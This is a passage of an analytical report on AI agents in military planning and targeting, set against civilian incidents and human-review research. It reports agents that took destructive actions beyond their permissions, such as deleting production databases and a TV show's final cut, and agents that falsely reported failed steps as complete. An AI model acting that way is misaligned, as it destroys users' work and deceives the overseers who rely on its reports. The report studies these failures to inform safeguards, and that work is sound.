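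Many incidents involve models that developers have since replaced, and companies fix specific faults. Replit, for example, now separates development databases from live ones automatically. But deletions have continued elsewhere. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show in October. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who says Claude Code deleted his work.

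### Studies that also count successes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' everyday use of agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. But Anthropic examined each call in isolation, so the study doesn't measure how many tasks failed. Claude also classified the calls, and some of the riskier actions may have been tests.

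Ordinary coding sessions mostly go well. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a language model scored real sessions for success and gave 87.5% of them at least 50, a fairly low bar. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found that agents had exceeded the request in about 10% of the failure episodes (not 10% of all sessions). Some had treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

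The best counts are of invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references match no known publication for innocent reasons, such as odd formatting, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models became common. By August 2025, the increase was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three archives and 1.9% in a fourth, which covers social science, law and the humanities. They estimate that the four archives took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

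Even when the totals are known, the estimated rate of invented references depends on the method. A Lancet study of PubMed Central, one of the same archives, found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Its figures for the end of 2025 imply a rate of roughly 0.01%, about 20 times lower than the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for that archive. The Lancet team filtered out doubtful cases and counted the rest one by one, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess over the old baseline. Both found a steep rise. In the Lancet study, papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

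### The same models in different software

Armed forces use the same models as civilians, including Claude, the model family behind the PocketOS deletion. Much hallucination comes from how developers train these models, so it should carry over readily to military use.

Specialised software reduces hallucination but doesn't remove it. Lawyers pay for legal research tools partly to avoid hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieved real documents before answering.

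Deletions depend more on the system around the model. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) treats agent failures as system failures, caused by a model's behaviour combined with its credentials, tools and delegated authority. PocketOS lost its backups because one request could destroy both copies. With read-only access to the database, the same model could not have deleted anything. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) likewise found that the design of coding agents and their tools affected how the agents misbehaved. With one software package, failures to follow instructions reached 98% on tasks that involved operating a computer system.

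Military systems may also run older models. Scale AI's Donovan, for example, ran on a model that was more than a year old. For a headquarters using an older model, the most relevant incident on the list may be one involving a model that civilians have stopped using.

### Where military conditions are more forgiving

A headquarters can restrict an agent more tightly than a start-up usually does. It already controls who may read, change and release each kind of record, and it can apply the same rules to agents. These rules work only if software enforces them. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) studied 30 public episodes with coding agents and found that even experienced developers sometimes could not tell an enforced rule from an instruction that the model was only supposed to follow. The freeze at Replit evidently did not block the deletion. An officer who tells an agent to leave the no-strike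 list alone has no more protection than Lemkin had, unless the database also blocks the change.

Military units also have the advantage of rehearsing with their whole staff, which few companies do before a task like a database update. A brigade practises the same planning steps many times before it uses them in war, so it has many chances to find its agent's regular failures.

Trained operators should help too, though experience changes both how much people supervise an agent and how they do it. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

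### Where they are less forgiving

Secrecy excludes many of the people who catch errors in civilian work. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, exposed the errors in the Deloitte report because he read it on a government website and knew that the professor had not written the book it cited. In court, an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check every citation. A classified estimate has far fewer readers, and an enemy who saw its errors would not point them out.

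Access rules can also make automated checks fail. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 searched legal databases and caught every citation to a case that did not exist, but only 18% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so the agent had nothing to compare the cited ones with. An agent checking an intelligence report would have the same problem if it lacked clearance for the original intercept.

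Staff work can also contain a higher share of irreversible actions than Anthropic's sample, where the share was 0.8%. Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible, so sending the summary to the operations section would count too. That was one of the seven tool calls in the imaginary brigade's update, or 14%. A mistaken strike would also do more harm than the Swedish producers suffered, because it would kill people. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the producers lost months of work and cannot air the show.

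Time pressure makes people skip existing checks, as senior officers reportedly did before the Minab strike. Companies face deadlines too, but most can postpone a software release when a test fails, while a commander with enemy tanks approaching a bridge often cannot wait.

The largest difference between civilian and military use may be feedback. In the 20,574 coding sessions, agents themselves corrected about 20% of the mistakes they made in operating the computer environment, often because an error message exposed the mistake at once. An intelligence estimate that puts a tank battalion in the wrong wood produces no error message. An agent may also miss its mistakes when it tests its own work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which had agents extend their own programs over many steps, found that the agents' tests repeated their misreadings of the task and so appeared to confirm them. An agent that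 misreads an order could repeat the misreading when it war-games its own plan, and so appear to confirm it.

War also produces unfamiliar situations, some of which an enemy creates on purpose. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where models have had a great deal of training and can often test the result. Civilian evidence therefore comes disproportionately from work that suits agents unusually well.

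The premise that military conditions are no more forgiving than civilian ones is therefore too broad. An agent that drafts training schedules in a peacetime barracks and cannot send or delete anything probably works in safer conditions than the agent at PocketOS. The premise is much more plausible for an agent that updates targets or sends orders during an operation.

### Kinds of failure and rates of failure

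A kind of failure should appear wherever its cause is present. Hallucination and false success both seem to come partly from training, and that cause remains when the user is in the military. The few military examples, such as Donovan's guessed movement times and the false report about the Chinese ship, fit this reasoning.

Failure rates also depend on the task, the model, the software and the people who check the result. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. In published papers and preprints, less than 2% of references are invented, because authors find many references without a model and remove some of the false ones. Anyone using the laboratory rates to predict what would happen in real papers would have correctly expected invented references to appear, but would have overestimated their share by a factor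 of at least ten.

Even among recent models doing the same work, the share of failed steps that agents report as complete varies greatly. In *Multi-step SWE*, it ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7. GenAI.mil offers Grok and not Claude, so the Pentagon could learn little about its own agents from an average across all the models tested.

It is fair to object that the broadest categories of failure carry over from civilian to military use only because they are vague. "Misread the instruction" can describe almost any bad result, and a prediction that nothing could contradict is worthless. The objection is weaker for hallucination and false success, because their definitions exclude some cases.

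In civilian tests, agents broke limits more often when nobody had stated them, and they made fewer false reports when someone else could see the result. A headquarters can reasonably expect both patterns to hold in its own work, though the size of each effect may differ.

### Predictions that a force could test

A force could check this reasoning in a large exercise by recording every task agents attempt, including the ones that go well. If the reasoning is right, the force should find the patterns listed below. The numerical thresholds are matters of judgement, but the force should set them before it sees the results.

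1. **Few new kinds.** Independent reviewers can place at least 90 of the first 100 failures in types that civilian studies already define. More than ten failures of new types would count against the claim that kinds transfer.
2. **Different rates.** On most tasks, the failure rate is at least twice or at most half the rate on the closest civilian test. If most rates come closer than that, civilian figures are more useful than they now seem.
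3. **Permissions stop some failures but not others.** Taking away an agent's power to delete and overwrite almost eliminates lost records, while the share of invented facts stays about the same.
4. **Confirmation reduces false reports.** Agents falsely report success less often when the recipient has to acknowledge a message than when only the agent can see whether it went out.
5. **Secrecy delays discovery.** When organisers plant the same error in two products, staff find it later in the one that fewer people may read.

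The records would need more detail than most public incident reports contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. Investigators can use these to tell whether a failure came from the system itself, from its surroundings or from a misunderstood request. METR also wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the model after a serious incident. In a military case, those researchers would need security clearances.

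An exercise might still be too small to compare failure rates. A force would need about 1,100 tasks under each condition to distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence. GenAI.mil has enough daily users to supply that many tasks in a morning, but the Pentagon has published no such sample.

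## Whether human reviewers can catch the errors

Armed forces usually respond to the risk of agent errors by leaving the final decision to a person, but that person can catch an error only by checking the information that would reveal it. Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship because they checked the intelligence behind it. Staff reviewed the building at Minab several times but never changed its record.

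### Approving, reading and verifying

Suppose the brigade's agent proposes a strike on the invented fuel company in grid square 4172. An officer can approve the target with a click in two seconds. Reading the entry takes a minute and would catch an obvious mistake, such as a grid square on the brigade's own side of the river. Verifying the target could take half an hour, because the officer has to open the radio intercept, see that it gives no location and perhaps ask for a drone to look. If the software logs only the click, the record is the same whether or not the officer verified anything.

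*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which collected users' own accounts of working with agents, found that people checked less when they were rushed or thought little was at stake. Some deliberately skipped checking work they considered unimportant, while others did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking properly. How much people interacted with an agent therefore did not show whether they were overseeing it effectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of users said they always verified a model's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One selective checker relied on a gut feeling that an answer was strange, which would not catch an invented grid reference because it looks like a real one.

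### The hours that review takes

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 targets in a day and an analyst needs 30 minutes to verify each one. That comes to 500 hours, or about 63 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If 2% of the targets are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they find 14 of the 20 errors and six pass. For N targets, an error rate e and a catch rate c, the number that pass is

N × e × (1 − c)

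The table changes this imaginary case in several ways. The catch rates are assumptions.

| Case | Analysts needed | Wrong targets | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 63 | 20 | 6 |
| 5,000 targets | 313 | 100 | 30 |
| Only 0.5% of targets wrong | 63 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 60 minutes each, 85% caught | 125 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 minutes each, 30% caught | 11 | 20 | 14 |

Improving the agent reduces the number of errors that get past review without adding reviewers, while increasing its output requires more reviewers and still lets more errors through.

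Central Command reportedly generated 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, the same number as in the starting case. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. Verifying all 5,000 at 30 minutes each would occupy 78 analysts on each of the four days. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that gives a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would take 313 analysts to verify. The Pentagon reportedly wants to reach 1,000 an hour, and verifying a full day's output at that rate would take 1,500 analysts.

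Actual targeting teams can be much smaller. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a former head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery says a 20-person team using Maven outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. He also says Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people split the review of that many decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, though the two statements may describe different work.

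Planners can do much of this checking before a war. The 63 analysts could verify 13,000 fixed sites in about 13 working days. They can't verify the location of a missile launcher in advance if it moves every night, and even a building's record goes out of date. The options for a plan are fewer, but they also take a long time to check. Two of the DASH-2 tools produced about 300 options per problem, which would take 25 hours to check at five minutes each.

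### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem the machine did not flag. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human or an AI, how well tested the adviser was said to be, and whether the recommendation was correct.

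Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on the adviser, not the resulting errors.

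Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public group.

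Those percentages understate the problem, because their totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is doubtful because the total for cadets seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, all the rounds with advice would come to about 519, close to the published total of 516.

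The result is still encouraging for military training. Cadets switched answers more often when they heard that an adviser was well tested (8.5%) than when they heard that it was still in testing (4.6%). A careful officer should treat an agent the same way. However, the cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%. They were students looking at aircraft shapes, and the experiment could not measure whether they overlooked problems the AI had not mentioned.

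Past accidents are hard to interpret. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Accounts differ on whether the crew trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much or too little. Crootof writes that Aegis labelled the airliner a fighter and that the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and that the crew rejected the identification.

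### A flawed plan at the Army War College

The closest evidence on staff planning comes from the Army War College game of 18 July 2025, in which a team took 30 minutes to see that Donovan's plan ignored resource limits. Because of lessons from earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start, but the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

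Wilcox and Metcalf report that one member still defended the plan after the team had seen the flaw, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf see two effects here. The first plan anchored the team, so its later thinking stayed close to that plan, and automation bias then led one player to defend the plan after the others had found the flaw. Their evidence is anecdotal, as they say, because it comes from one team and one remark. A forceful colonel's first idea can anchor a staff in the same way. The team did find the error, but in a real operation it might have sent out a warning order during those 30 minutes.

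### How many errors reviewers catch

The assumed catch rate of 70% may be too high. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged, according to a summary by epocrates. Of the 20 doctors, 90% considered the drafts trustworthy. If reviewers caught only a third of the wrong targets, about 13 of the 20 would pass.

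Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others.

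Experience helps more, but experienced reviewers still miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

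Other reviewers did much better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after good advice in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *For the record*, a review of research on dictated medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

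An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 model-written drafts, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Catch rates range from about a fifth, among the inexperienced radiologists, to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the reviewers and the kind of error. A headquarters that has not measured its own reviewers' catch rate has little basis for assuming it is 70%.

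### Why rare errors in fluent text get through

People get worse at spotting something as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, a pattern that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes as well documented. If an analyst spends 30 minutes on each target and 2% of the targets are wrong, the analyst meets an error about once every 25 hours, or about every three eight-hour shifts. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are wrong, the analyst meets one about every 63 shifts. By then, the analyst has approved hundreds of correct targets in a row and has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

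Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people showed more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The medical experiments planted errors in 22% to 50% of the suggestions doctors saw, so reviewers who face rare errors might do worse than those doctors did.

A language model writes an invented fact as fluently as a true one, which removes some of the usual signs of error. When a tired officer writes an estimate, a muddled sentence or a wrong unit name may prompt a colleague to look closer. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. In *MA-Bench*, omissions made up about 60% of the models' failures on required points.

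Tiredness makes errors harder to catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can examine and reviewers begin to respond to repeated approval requests by reflex. Reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, so a reviewer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may soon be checking another.

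### When checking costs as much as the work

An officer checking a mission analysis for missing assumptions has to read the order and its annexes and work out what the mission requires, which is most of the work of writing the analysis. If the officer checks properly, the agent saves only the time it would have taken to type the document.

Doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients have already run into this. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per reply and warns that review and editing could offset it. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 conversations and found that the drafts often missed the clinical context and could add work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). One of the team's doctors told Today's Hospitalist that rewriting three-quarters of a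 draft may take longer than starting from scratch.

Some staff work is much easier to check than to do. Finding the best route for 200 lorries may take an hour, while checking that every bridge on it can bear their weight takes a few minutes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that a machine's explanations reduce over-reliance when people find it easier to verify its answer than to solve the problem themselves. A headquarters gains most by giving agents this kind of work.

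### What is known of review in targeting

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Lavender, a system that looked for people with apparent links to Hamas, at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets. It was not a language model. Airwars recounts that an unnamed Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could approve the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with about 2,300 shifts at 30 minutes per target.

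Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the results to the confidence level Israeli commanders chose to accept. Both accounts can be partly true, because one man's description of his own work does not show how everyone worked. A commander who accepts more uncertainty also gives reviewers less reason to look closely.

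The Pentagon has shut down most of its effort to reduce civilian harm, removing many of the people whose job was to question targets. Crootof cites experts who found that success rates in special operations missions rose as rates of civilian harm fell, which contradicts any concern commanders might have that such reviewers hinder operations.

Outsiders cannot measure how well review works if the military does not record where AI was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way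 of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the officer had described.

The second statement undermines the first. It also means nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes and compare it with the rate for other strikes. Better records are possible, since the agency that runs the original Project Maven already puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI. That label would have to carry through to the strike report. For agents, the record should also include the model version, the sources the reviewer opened and what the reviewer changed.

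### Showing reviewers the source

Software can make verification faster by putting the evidence beside the claim. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 members of the public, who judged AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages that software had retrieved from it, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

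The last two columns give estimates of how many errors each group caught, calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy figures and the 30%.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Retrieved passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
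| Model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

Explanations saved reviewers the most time, but reviewers who saw them missed the most errors and trusted the AI more. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a model told to argue both sides might do less harm. Passages were a good compromise for simple facts. For lists and summaries, reviewers did best with the full article, although the difference between it and the passages could be due to chance.

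A staff should therefore show reviewers the sentence from the intercept next to the grid reference, and have them read the full reports when checking a judgement about what the enemy intends. Neither check would reveal an error like the one in the Minab record, where the source itself was wrong.

Rejecting a claim also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approving a claim takes one click and rejecting it requires a form, tired officers will approve more claims.

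### Deciding where to spend the hours

Reviewers do not have to divide the 500 hours in the starting case equally among the targets. They could spend two hours on each of the 100 targets closest to homes, schools and hospitals, and 20 minutes on each of the other 900. If they then caught 95% of the errors in the first group and 60% in the second, they would miss about seven errors instead of six, but the expected number near civilians would fall from 0.6 to 0.1. They would have to sort the targets using maps and population data, because a target's own record can be wrong, as it was at Minab.

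An agent's accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review it needs. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how much review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. In one comparison reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% target. The system that needed less review probably gave better clues about which results to check.

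Sampling is useful for measuring an agent's error rate but does little to catch errors in individual targets. If 20 of 1,000 targets contain errors, a perfect check of 100 targets takes 50 hours and has an 88% chance of finding at least one error, but on average it finds only two. Sampling may be enough for training schedules, where staff can correct the remaining errors later.

A staff can test its reviewers too, by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with images of fake weapons. Planting errors would also make them more frequent, which should help reviewers stay alert. The software must keep the planted errors out of any real order.

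### Second analysts and second models

A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors, independently of the first, would cut the six remaining errors to about two but take another 500 hours. The gain is smaller if both reviewers start from the agent's entry, because the same convincing sentence can mislead them both. A better approach is to give the second reviewer the imagery without the label and ask what the building is.

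Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites studies in which such measures did not make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. Both findings can be true if reviewers reject more advice of every kind, good and bad. Trials should therefore count how often reviewers reject good targets as well as how often they accept bad ones.

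Other models can help check for errors. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models working in sequence found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and flagged inconsistencies in content that human reviewers had missed. They did this only when told to audit, and copied existing mistakes, including an invalid trial number, when the task was to update a guideline.

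An agent's conclusion can also bias the model checking it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about a piece of work could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence. Telling the model to ignore earlier claims risked making it ignore helpful corrections too. It is safer to give the checking model the original reports first, and the agent's conclusion only after the checking model has reached its own.

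People should still review some of the items a model does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks of US food-benefit payments. When people reviewed only the cases AI flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions met their error target, depending on how many errors the AI detected. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases, 25 to 27 did.

### Producing only what people can verify

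A commander can also limit the agent's output to what analysts can check. Twenty analysts who need 30 minutes per target can verify 320 in an eight-hour shift, so the agent would send the 320 highest-priority targets and hold the rest. By contrast, one New York health system generated AI drafts for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that this added to the review burden and that staff used only 19.4% of the drafts.

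A cap causes delay. A missile launcher that is about to fire may be target number 321, and the people it would hit cannot wait for the next shift. The commander could move urgent targets to the front of the queue, but then someone has to monitor how many are marked urgent, because the cap no longer limits anything if half of them are.

### Comparison with a staff that has no agent

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that people make these mistakes too, and that if tired reviewers are unreliable, they are also unreliable when they check human work. In the audit of discharge notes, the model's drafts left out six items, and doctors writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. Human misidentification also caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

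Staffs can also use the time that agents save to check the work more thoroughly. The Staff College's agents needed four person-hours for a mission analysis that took 14 officers about 70. A staff could spend 40 hours verifying the agents' version and still save about 26. But commanders may not use the time this way. Colonel Bell's battalions used it for rehearsals and obstacles, which was a reasonable choice, and the planners of the first strikes on Iran reportedly used it for more targets.

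The comparison also depends on whether one counts the error rate or the number of errors. Suppose a staff without agents proposes 100 targets in a day and 2% are still wrong after review, leading to two mistaken strikes. The staff with agents in the starting case proposes 1,000 targets and lets through 0.6%, a much lower error rate, but this leads to six mistaken strikes, three times as many. If that staff had stopped at 100 targets, it could have spent five of its 500 hours on each one.
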